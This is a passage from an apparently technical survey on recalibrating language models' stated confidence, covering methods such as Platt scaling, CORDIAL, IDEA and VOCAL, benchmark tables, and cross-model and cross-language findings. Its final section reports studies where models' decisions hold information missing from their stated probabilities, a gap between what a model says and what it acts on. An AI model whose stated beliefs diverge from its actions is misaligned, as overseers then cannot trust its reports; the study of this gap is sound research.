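Here x is the rating or a score computed from it. The method assumes that each one-unit increase in x changes the log odds of a right answer by the same amount. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the log odds of the stated confidence as x. The fitted slope a was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task, so the conversion never changed the order of the answers.

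Beta calibration adds a third number. For a score s between 0 and 1:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a × log(s) − b × log(1 − s) + c

If a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling on the log odds of s. If they differ, the curve can bend more at one end than at the other. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) describes this method as more flexible than Platt scaling. The formula follows from assuming that the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong answers each have a beta distribution. A scale with five possible scores can satisfy that assumption only roughly.

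The table shows these methods applied to the 200 answers. For the last two columns, the five levels start at the midpoints of five equal intervals between 0 and 1 (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), because the log odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.

| Rating | Correct | Smoothed accuracy | Platt, x = rating | Platt, x = log odds of slice | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
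| 2 | 6 of 15 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 14 of 25 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 39 of 60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 76 of 90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Platt scaling again requires a choice about how far apart the levels are. A rating of 4 becomes 0.702 if the levels are numbered 1 to 5 but 0.678 if the slices are used, so only the first clears a threshold of 0.7. The record of 39 correct answers out of 60 is compatible with both values, so it doesn't show which is right. Counting avoids this choice because it doesn't use distances between levels.

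Both curves can also fail when a model uses few levels. If it uses only two, Platt scaling fits the accuracy at each exactly but has no data on the other levels, while beta calibration has infinitely many solutions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* warns that the fitted slope can become huge if nearly all the confidences are close to 1. The same happens if every answer rated 5 is right and every other answer is wrong. A penalty that pulls a towards 1 and b towards 0 keeps the fitted values from becoming extreme.

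*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares several methods on stated confidence, fitting each on half the answers and testing it on the other half. Temperature scaling, in this setting, is Platt scaling on the log odds without b. Histogram binning counts accuracy within groups of scores. The figures are ECE:

| Model and questions | Raw | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
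| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 | 0.021 |

Temperature scaling does badly on the first three rows because it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below 0.5. Stating 0.5 for answers that are right about 20% of the time would give an error of 0.302. Platt scaling can move confidences below 0.5, but its tiny errors don't show that the ratings are useful, because a constant close to the overall accuracy would give errors as small.

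The best method varies between studies. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most on maths questions, starting from token probabilities. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which had larger training sets, replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or histogram binning changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. The choice hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but Platt scaling is probably the safer default when there is little, provided that somebody checks its values against the raw counts.

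### When the outcome is itself a level

Sometimes the recorded outcome is another rating, such as the score a person gave to the same text. Proportional-odds regression extends Platt scaling to this case. For an outcome z with ordered levels:

P(z ≤ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(α_k − β × x)))

Each boundary between levels has its own fitted cutoff α_k, so the levels of the outcome need not be evenly spaced. All boundaries share the slope β, so raising x by one multiplies the odds of exceeding any given level by the same factor, which gives the method its name. The assumption of a shared slope fails if a model separates bad reviews from average ones well but can't distinguish four stars from five. If a level is missing from the fitting data, the data don't determine the cutoffs around it. With only two outcomes, right and wrong, the method is Platt scaling.

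In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such a model to predict human scores from the scores of six language model judges. With 20 to 320 human labels, it improved accuracy, calibration and log loss over the raw scores. A version that ignored the order of the levels performed about as well, so the benefit came more from the labels than from the ordering. The researchers worry most that the assumed model may be wrong. They also found that the judges scored long answers lower than people did, so a correction fitted on short answers could be inaccurate for long ones.

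Quantile matching takes another approach. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, convert a judge's score j to the human score that has the same rank:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ gives the lowest human score whose cumulative share is at least that large. Suppose a judge gives scores of 1 to 5 to 5, 10, 15, 40 and 30% of texts, and people give the same scores to 20, 25, 30, 15 and 10%. 70% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower. Among human scores, 45% are 2 or lower and 75% are 3 or lower, so the judge's 4 becomes a 3. The streaming version updates both sets of shares after every new label.

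Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods on five collections of texts with five-point human scores, and streaming quantile matching ranked first overall. It reduced the median error relative to the human scores by 31%, to 0.53 of a level, and the gap between the distributions of model and human scores by 28%. Isotonic regression had a similar error, 0.57, but it widened the gap between the distributions because it pulls scores towards the average.

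Quantile matching is for putting one rater's scores on another rater's scale, and a matching distribution is only weak evidence that the converted scores are accurate. The formula doesn't use the pairing of human scores with texts, so it would reproduce the human distribution even if the judge had scored at random. The method also gives poor probabilities of correctness. In the 200-answer example, 31% of the answers are wrong, and ratings of 1 to 3 make up the lowest 25%. Quantile matching would convert those ratings to "wrong" and every 4 or 5 to "right", although only 65% of the answers rated 4 are correct.

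### CORDIAL: treating the model's rating as a noisy reading

*CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) starts with the whole distribution that a model assigns to the rating levels before it writes one. It treats that distribution as a noisy reading of a true level, such as the number of stars a reviewer gave. In the paper's tests, the raw distributions were far too narrow. The most probable level got an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96, but for the main model, Qwen2.5 7B, it was the true level in only 66% to 75% of Amazon reviews and 32% of video transcripts rated for sentiment.

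The errors also had a direction. Reviewers tended to give more stars than the model had read from their text. A common correction for an unreliable rater can't fix that. It trusts the reading with a weight w and otherwise falls back on how common each level is:

corrected distribution = w × reading + (1 − w) × overall shares

Suppose the model is certain of three stars, the true rating is four, and 20% of all reviews have four stars. The formula gives four stars a probability of (1 − w) × 0.20, which is at most 0.20, the probability it would get if the model were ignored (w = 0). Lowering w moves probability back towards the overall shares, without favouring the neighbouring level.

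CORDIAL has five parameters instead:

1. **Temperature** flattens or sharpens the model's distribution.
2. **Gain** stretches the scale if the model avoids the ends, or shrinks it if the model exaggerates.
3. **Offset** moves every reading up or down.
4. **Concentration** sets how widely the true level scatters around the corrected reading.
5. **Strength** sets how much weight the result gets against the overall shares.

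The method converts a reported level y into a centre, c = gain × y + offset. The probability of each true level z is proportional to exp(−κ(z − c)²), where κ is the concentration. If the model spreads its probability over several reported levels, the method averages the results for those levels. It then mixes in the overall shares of the true levels, in an amount set by the strength parameter. A variant uses the mean of the model's distribution as y.

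When a model is certain of three stars, a correction with a gain of 1, an offset of 0.6, a concentration of 1 and a strength of 0.9 puts the centre at 3.6. If the overall shares of one to five stars are 5, 5, 10, 20 and 60%, the corrected probabilities are about 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.45 and 0.13, so four stars becomes the most likely rating.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with this correction, a higher reading never leads to a lower prediction. One distribution counts as higher than another if, at every level, it has no more probability at or below that level. Raising the centre moves the bell-shaped curve up in this sense, and averaging the curves and mixing in the same overall shares both preserve this order. More flexible methods don't have this property. Dirichlet calibration, which has 30 parameters for five levels, noticeably reversed the order of some neighbouring readings in 45% to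 70% of fits on 20 labels.

The finished system is a weighted combination of these corrections and three standard methods, one of which can reverse the order. The guarantee doesn't cover the combination, which reversed the order in up to 10% of fits.

### What a few labels buy

Wang and colleagues measured log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the true level), where lower is better. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B on music reviews (five levels) and the video transcripts (seven levels). The "standard combination" is CORDIAL's final mixture without the five-parameter corrections.

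| Method | Music, 20 labels | Music, 200 labels | Transcripts, 20 labels | Transcripts, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution | 1.339 | 1.339 | 5.806 | 5.806 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.693 | 0.544 | 1.682 | 1.662 |
| Proportional-odds regression | 0.787 | 0.454 | 1.540 | 1.186 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.982 | 0.449 | 2.020 | 1.221 |
| Standard combination | 0.519 | 0.426 | 1.383 | 1.183 |
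| CORDIAL | 0.473 | 0.420 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

On the music reviews, CORDIAL with 20 labels raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the true rating from 26% to 62%. The standard combination achieves most of that gain without CORDIAL, reaching about 60%. On the transcripts, an uninformative prediction that spreads the probability evenly over seven levels would score 1.946. The raw distribution does much worse than this, and Dirichlet calibration with 20 labels does slightly worse.

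Wang and colleagues tested every pairing of four models and four datasets with between 5 and 100 labels. CORDIAL had the lowest log loss in 76 of the 80 settings. For the main model, it did as well with 20 labels as the standard combination with 28 to 54. Part of the advantage with very few labels comes from averaging over many plausible parameter values instead of using only the best-fitting ones. This averaging reduced log loss by up to 0.134 with ten labels or fewer, but didn't help with 100 or more.

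With enough data, flexibility wins. Dirichlet calibration clearly overtook CORDIAL at 500 to 2,000 labels, depending on the dataset. Wang and colleagues give a rule of thumb for where this happens:

n* = (parameters of flexible method − parameters of simple method) ÷ (2 × δ)

Here δ is how much better the flexible method would be with unlimited data. On the music reviews δ was about 0.018, so the estimated crossover is (30 − 5) ÷ 0.036, or about 700 labels. The observed crossover was at 1,000.

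### From a true level to a probability of truth

CORDIAL predicts which level a person chose or would choose. A system that wants the probability that a statement is true needs a further step:

P(true) = Σ P(level z) × P(true, given level z)

The last term is a table of accuracies by confidence level, which has to come from checked claims. If the corrected distribution above described a person's confidence level, and the smoothed accuracies from the 200 answers applied to that person, the sum would be about 0.63. The sum also assumes that the text carries no information about whether the claim is true beyond the confidence level it implies, which is doubtful when a user gives reasons or names a source.

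### IDEA: learning the values from the model's own answers

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fits the values of a verbal scale without any recorded outcomes. The system makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. A language model first lists relevant factors, such as stable employment and a good credit history. The system then describes up to 256 combinations of these factors to the model, which rates how likely the outcome is for each on seven levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

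Two things are now unknown, the number that each level stands for and the weight of each factor in the decision. Knowing either would make it easy to estimate the other. He and colleagues use expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between them:

1. Start with values from earlier research, such as 0.85 for "likely".
2. For each combination, estimate the probability the model had in mind by averaging the level's current value with the prediction of a decision model (a logistic regression on the factors). If "likely" stands for 0.85 and the decision model predicts 0.70, the estimate is about 0.78.
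3. Refit the decision model to these estimates.
4. Set each level's value to the average estimate for the combinations that received that level, within limits that keep the levels in order.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit stops improving.

The method requires the levels to follow a consistent order. He and colleagues tested this on 7,680 pairs of combinations, where one combination had all the other's favourable factors and at least one more. The model rated the better combination at least as likely as the other in 87.6% of pairs, ranging from 80.8% to 94.2% across datasets and model sizes. Ties count as consistent, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score 100%. Outright reversals were therefore fairly uncommon, but the levels may not distinguish much between combinations.

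*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, used the same seven levels with hand-chosen fixed values of 0, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100%. It learned the effect of each factor from 128 of the model's ratings per scenario. He and colleagues tested what fitting the values adds by running IDEA with its starting values held fixed. With Qwen3 32B, average accuracy fell from 78.6% to 71.8%. On a test of which of two conditions better supports an outcome, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.693 to 0.632. More than half the loss in accuracy came from a single dataset on share prices, where accuracy fell from 69.3% to 51.6%. The fixed values ran from 0.05 to 0.95, so this isn't an exact test of BIRD's values, which include the troublesome 0 and 1.

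He et al. call the resulting probabilities calibrated, but their tests cover decisions and rankings, and they report no ECE or Brier score. The "exact calibration" in their results means that an expert can set one factor's influence to exactly three times another's.

This procedure probably can't ensure calibration, because its fitted values don't depend on how often borrowers actually default. If a recession doubled the default rate, the language model's ratings of hypothetical applicants would stay the same. The procedure would then produce the same probabilities as before, and they couldn't be calibrated at both default rates.

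The ratings don't fully determine the values, even as a description of the model. If every level stood for 0.5 and the decision model always predicted 0.5, the ratings and predictions would agree perfectly. IDEA avoids this useless solution through its starting values, the limits on each level, a penalty for predictions on the wrong side of 0.5, and the stopping rule, so these choices partly determine how far apart the levels end up.

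Fitting to a model's own answers can still remove noise and make its judgments more consistent, and the higher accuracy suggests that it did so here. If the model's beliefs are roughly right on average, the probabilities may be too. A developer would have to compare the probabilities with real outcomes to find out, and could then apply Platt scaling to IDEA's output.

### VOCAL: fitting phrases to correctness

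VOCAL, a method from Duan and colleagues, assigns a value to each phrase so that the average value of the phrases in an answer predicts whether the answer is right. It fits these values by minimising log loss on questions with known answers. If every answer contained exactly one phrase and the fit had no other terms, each phrase's value would be the share of answers containing it that were right, as in the counting method.

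The other term helps with rare phrases by penalising different values for similar phrases. Data on "almost certain" can then inform the value for "virtually certain", which models seldom use. By default, VOCAL measures similarity by shared sequences of three units. If those units are letters, the penalty would pull the values of opposites together but not those of synonyms. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.67, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty has a small weight, so it may do little harm, but a measure based on meaning would be better.

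VOCAL places no order on the phrases, so it can correct for a model that uses them the wrong way round, as GPT-4o did on maths word problems. VOCAL raised the AUROC there from 0.41 with the human-assigned values to about 0.6. No conversion that keeps the human order could have done that, and isotonic regression would have merged the reversed phrases into one value. Developers should enforce the order when they have only a few dozen labels, because a reversal is then probably noise, but they should accept a reversal that persists over hundreds.

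The evidence on calibration is less direct, because Duan and colleagues stretched the fitted scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 before computing ECE, which discarded the probabilities the fit had produced. The stretched scores had an average ECE of 0.131 for GPT-4o on three sets of questions. Isotonic regression then lowered this to 0.028, compared with 0.036 to 0.057 for six other confidence measures given the same treatment.

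### How many labels a conversion needs

Estimating a level's accuracy by counting takes about 90 answers at that level for a margin of 10 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. In the 200-answer example, only level 5 has that many. Only 5% of answers are rated 1, so a developer would need roughly 1,800 questions to estimate the accuracy of that level as precisely. The problem is worse for models that give nearly all their answers the same two or three ratings, though the meaning of the rare levels then matters less.

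Fitting a curve takes fewer labels than counting, since every answer helps to fit the curve's two or three parameters. Under the crossover rule from CORDIAL, counting would start to outperform Platt scaling on the ratings at about 460 answers if the observed accuracies in the example were exactly right.

Experiments suggest a similar range of sample sizes. VOCAL's AUROC rose from about 0.52 with 100 training samples to 0.60 with 500. Predicting human scores takes fewer labels. Subasic and colleagues found that methods fitted in a single step had only 4.3% less error with the full set of labels than with a tenth of it, and that stopping after a fixed 100 or 200 labels worked better than five automatic stopping rules. The type of task mattered more than the number of labels. Every method performed poorly on a dataset in which each item had its own scoring criteria, because a single conversion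 can't fit different scales.

### Moving a conversion to another task, model or user

A conversion depends on how hard the questions were. Suppose a model's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones equally well on a new task, but the model's overall accuracy is 40% instead of 69%. In the 200 answers, a rating of 5 is 2.44 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. Multiplying 2.44 by the new overall odds of a right answer, 0.4 ÷ 0.6, gives odds of 1.63, so answers rated 5 are right 62% of the time instead of 84%. For answers rated 4, the rate falls from 65% to 36%.

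If only the difficulty has changed, the developer can keep the slope a in Platt scaling and adjust the intercept b. This requires an estimate of overall accuracy on the new task, which fifty labelled answers give to within about 14 percentage points either way. If the model also uses the rating scale differently on the new task, the developer also has to refit the slope.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of confidence in model judges had not tested whether a conversion fitted on one task works on another. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports partial success for question answering. A learned correction lowered ECE by 13.9 points on average when its training and test questions came from different sets, and by more when they came from the same set. Transfer was fairly stable between trivia and science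 questions but weaker to and from PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things.

Phrase values transfer moderately well between models. Duan and colleagues fitted VOCAL to one model's answers to science questions and tested it on another's, getting AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72. This shows that the models rank the phrases similarly, but is weak evidence about calibration.

CORDIAL's parameters have the same meaning on every task, so Wang and colleagues could use fits from other datasets as a starting point. On Amazon reviews, this lowered log loss by 0.017 with five labels and by 0.003 with 100. Starting from Amazon fits made the results on the transcripts slightly worse with the fewest labels, probably because the model's errors there tend towards the extremes instead of downwards.

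People also differ in how they use a scale, and one number per person captures a useful part of this difference. Wang and colleagues fitted a conversion to 1,000 labels from many users, then learned a single shift up or down the scale for each user. For users with at least eleven earlier labelled texts, the shift lowered log loss by 0.044 to 0.100. It worked better than learning how reliable each user's text was, because a single weight does not correct directional errors, whether they come from a user or a model.

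That shift describes how a person's ratings relate to what they write, not how often their beliefs are true. Learning how often they are true requires checked outcomes for that person's own claims, and few systems will ever have 90 of those for each level. A workable compromise is to fit one slope to everyone's claims and a separate b for each person, pulled strongly towards the group's value until that person has enough checked outcomes to justify moving it.

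## Whether the ratings of models and people are calibrated

A developer could skip the fitting described above if ratings already matched how often the rated claims turn out to be true, but those of language models seldom do. Their ratings usually rank answers better than chance, sometimes much better, but tend to be too high. The size of the error varies with the model, task, language and wording of the question. People's ratings have some of the same problems, though the research on them is older and concerns different kinds of claims.

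### From training a model to simply asking it

In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic questions. The training data were about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on problems of that type. They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for always stating the single confidence level that had worked best in training. On multiplication and division, the two methods were about equal, at 0.155 and 0.153.

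GPT-3's training carried over to new questions, but its confidence still partly reflected the difficulty of the training problems. It was too cautious on questions with several right answers because it typically got 65% of those right, compared with only 21% of the training problems. A version that used five levels instead of numbers did about as well. Arbitrary names for the levels worked slightly better than words such as "lowest", so the model probably learned what each level meant from the examples rather than from their names.

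The training confidences described a type of problem rather than a particular answer. GPT-3 might learn to give 10 × 10 = 100 low confidence because it gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. A confidence rating that tracks only difficulty can still score very well on the usual measures. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which a rater that knew the chance of success on each question and ignored the answer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

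Tian and colleagues asked chat models for a probability without further training. Because token probabilities were not available for several of these models, the researchers compared the stated probability with how often the same answer came up in ten attempts. The stated probability had the lower calibration error in 12 of 15 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4 on trivia, the calibration error, calculated with squared gaps, was 0.024 for the stated probability and 0.078 for repeated attempts. On TruthfulQA the errors were 0.350 and 0.445, so even the stated probability was poorly calibrated. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, and keeping the most probable one reduced the error for all five models on science questions and TruthfulQA. GPT-4's error on the science questions fell from 0.201 to 0.056. On trivia, where the error was already small, the extra guesses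 made little difference.

Broader tests soon gave less encouraging results. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that the broad tests of that period also showed that the prompt has large effects and that no way of asking works best everywhere.

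### Useful order, inflated numbers

Newer models are still overconfident, at least on hard questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each conjecture and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers dropped 13 conjectures that had already been solved or had faulty wording. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87.

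| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

The stated probabilities add up to about 54 solved problems. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from stating 0.5 every time or the 0.093 from stating the true success rate of 0.103. The probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 0.75 had a success rate of 24%, against 7% for the rest, so the ranking would have helped a mathematician with time for only 17 problems decide which to choose.

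Shifting the intercept, as in Platt scaling, would correct most of the numbers. Dividing the odds of every stated probability by about 16 turns 0.525 into 0.06 and 0.825 into 0.23, and lowers the expected number of solutions to nine. But nobody could have picked 16 before seeing the results.

Two things limit how far this result generalises. With nine successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from just above 0.5 to about 0.9. The model also chose its own problems, and selecting those that look most solvable tends to favour ones whose chances it overestimates. Its probabilities might be less inflated for problems someone else had chosen.

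The same result appears in a milder form with ordinary factual questions. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared percentages with hedged wording. For the hedged wording, they prompted the model to hedge when unsure and used a small trained model to convert the resulting sentence into a number.

| Model and questions | ECE, percentage | ECE, hedged | AUROC, percentage | AUROC, hedged |
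|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5 mini, NQ-Open | 0.322 | 0.211 | 0.739 | 0.602 |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 0.327 | 0.231 | 0.791 | 0.665 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.734 | 0.562 |
| gpt-oss-120b, NQ-Open | 0.312 | 0.236 | 0.711 | 0.684 |
| gpt-oss-120b, PopQA | 0.306 | 0.250 | 0.739 | 0.715 |

Percentages ranked the answers at least as well as hedged wording in every row, but hedged wording had the lower ECE in four of the six. Percentages are therefore the better choice for somebody who plans to recalibrate anyway. The AUROC figures are slightly inflated for both, because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer with zero confidence, so a model gets credit for declining to answer as well as for rating its answers. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning had the lowest ECE in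 all six rows, but it requires many more calls to the model.

Some models come much closer to calibration. The best figures are from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and details such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

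A random guesser is a weak baseline, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by always stating a probability of 0.827. The questions also vary unusually widely in difficulty, since nearly all the models found the calculations easy and could only guess about the kiosk. A model can therefore do well just by recognising the type of question. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types, so overconfidence is common in these systems but not universal.

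Within each generation, the larger model had the better score. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to standard improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117, but the score was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Newer models did not always do better. Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, did worse than the previous generation.

### The same level from different models

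A conversion that works for one model can be useless for another, even with the same scale and prompt. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open-weight models on word pairs. In some pairs the user supplied both words, and in others the model made up the second one. The model later judged where the second word had come from and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

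In the main experiment, the models went through a whole block of pairs before judging any of them, and they made 72,000 judgments in total. Ranjan and colleagues fitted a proportional-odds regression to the ratings, with predictors that included the model, the experimental condition and whether each judgment was correct. The model had by far the largest effect. Compared with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the odds of giving a higher rating were 0.44 times as large for Llama 4 and 17.85 times as large for one 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

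If the 12-billion-parameter Gemma gives a 5 or 6 half the time, then in the same situation and with the same accuracy, Llama 4 would give one 31% of the time and the larger Gemma 95% of the time. A 5 is therefore a fairly strong rating from Llama 4 but close to the usual one from the larger Gemma, so no single table of probabilities for the six levels can suit both models.

Correctness, by contrast, made almost no difference to the ratings in this experiment. On average, the models rated right judgments 0.001 of a level higher than wrong ones, because two small effects nearly cancelled out. They rated right judgments 0.06 of a level higher when they received no feedback, and 0.06 lower when they were told after each reply whether it was correct. With feedback and the shorter block of pairs, Llama 3.3 70B got better at the task, but its AUROC fell to 0.34, meaning that its wrong judgments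 tended to have higher ratings than its right ones.

The same models had done better when each judgment came right after its word pair, with clearly higher confidence in correct judgments. A developer who tests ratings on single questions could therefore get a good result that doesn't hold in a long conversation. Fitting a separate conversion for each model would correct for differences in how freely the models use high ratings, but it would not solve this problem.

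These are small to medium-sized models. Remembering who supplied a word is also an unusual task, so the 40-fold spread may well be different for factual questions. It probably wouldn't disappear, though, because a 1-to-6 scale doesn't specify what a 5 should mean.

### Changes of wording

Rewording the request has an effect similar to that of switching models, but smaller. Xia and colleagues kept the answers of nine models fixed and asked for confidence in seven ways. The prompts varied the numerical scale, replaced "confidence" with "probability" or "certainty", or offered a list of phrases. For one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series, the converted ratings ran from 0.05 to 0.95, with an average of 0.70. A wrong answer from Mistral about a dance competition received ratings between 0.80 and 1.

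Across all the models, stated confidence changed more with the prompt than the four other methods the researchers tested, which included token probabilities and a separately trained predictor. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the prompts for the other methods differed only by small rewordings of the request for an answer, while the prompts for stated confidence changed the scale or asked for phrases, which the researchers converted to numbers with a fixed table. Some of the variation must come from that conversion. For a working system, the cause hardly matters because the stored number changes either way.

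Rewording a prompt may change the order of the ratings less than their values, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet ranked questions similarly under two phrasings in the comparison described earlier. Xia and colleagues also found that larger models were steadier than smaller ones. A developer should still refit the conversion after editing the prompt, because the prompt is part of it.

The other test was whether confidence changes when the answer does. Stated confidence did worse than random numbers. Asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, Mistral gave answers including drama, rap, rock and reggae, and rated every answer between 0.85 and 0.95. At most one of those four could have been right, so a system that stored them all as beliefs would hold probabilities that add up to at least 3.4 when they should add up to no more than 1.

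### Other languages

The most thorough comparison of languages is *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, from November 2026. It tests 23 versions of open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. It compares four sources of confidence: the token probability of the chosen letter, agreement among ten sampled answers, a verbal hedge and a stated percentage. The token probability was the best calibrated and the stated percentage was the worst.

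That seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but the tasks differ. When the answer is one of four letters, the probability of the letter is the probability of the answer, whereas in free text the probability is spread over many wordings of the same answer. When the researchers removed the answer options for five of the models, the verbal hedges had a lower ECE than average token probability (0.490 against 0.537). Neither signal was good at separating correct from incorrect answers there, with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.554 respectively.

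The models had a significantly lower ECE in English than in every other language except French. Part of this gap comes from their higher accuracy in English. But the gap remained in a regression that controlled for accuracy, so language seems to affect calibration independently. Language had a weaker effect on AUROC, which suggests that changing the language shifts the confidence scores more than their ranking.

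The size of the language effect also depended on how the models reported their confidence. With verbal hedges, 42 of the 84 comparisons between languages, across all metrics, showed a significant difference. With stated percentages, only 10 did, partly because those results were noisier. Accuracy also explained more of the calibration error with percentages. A developer who has to use one conversion for several languages may therefore be slightly safer with percentages, even though percentages were worse calibrated overall.

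Calibration is probably worse in languages with less training text. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared English with African languages. On AfriMMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the expected calibration error in the African languages was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were about equal. The extra error in stated confidence appeared in six of seven models, and it remained on questions where both prompts led to the same answer. The difference was small on another set, AfriXNLI, so a developer couldn't measure the extra error once for each language and subtract it.

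Readers differ by language too. For the multilingual study, ten native speakers of each language read hedged answers and estimated the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to have in mind. After the researchers excluded unreliable raters, the average range was 39–61% in English, 34–60% in Japanese and 47–69% in Italian. The differences were largest for the most and least confident answers. GPT-5 mini wrote different sentences in each language, so some of the gap may come from its choice of words rather than from how people read hedges. A phrase table has to account for differences in both wording and interpretation.

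### Whether the model acts on its stated probability

A number can be badly calibrated and still be what the model goes by, just as a person can sincerely believe something false. The test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* checks for this without assuming any particular goals. The researchers allowed the model any preferences over outcomes, and some randomness in its choices, provided that better options became more likely. Even such a loosely rational agent must meet two conditions:

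- **Nothing held back.** Among cases with the same stated probability, the model's decision must not help to predict the outcome.
- **Decisions follow beliefs.** As the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the condition is present.

These conditions are provably close to everything an outside observer can check. If both hold, some near-rational agent with exactly those beliefs would behave in the same way. Meeting both conditions would not prove sincerity, because a clever enough liar could also meet them.

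The first condition is easy to confuse with calibration. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 60% probability of being ill, and 120 of them are ill. The model is perfectly calibrated. If it diagnoses the illness in 100 of them, and 70 of those 100 are ill, compared with 50 of the other 100, it still fails the condition.

The tests covered GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each received 200 cases in each of four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In separate conversations, the models stated a probability or chose whether to diagnose, rule out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. Recalibrating the probabilities with isotonic regression did not help. It couldn't have helped with the 200 patients in the example either, because any conversion gives them all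 the same new number.

The models left different amounts of information out of their stated probabilities. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. For GPT-5 on diabetes, the reduction was below 1%. Most models did better on the second condition. Nine combinations of model and task clearly met it, six were compatible with a weaker version that allows choices to stay the same, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever violated it.

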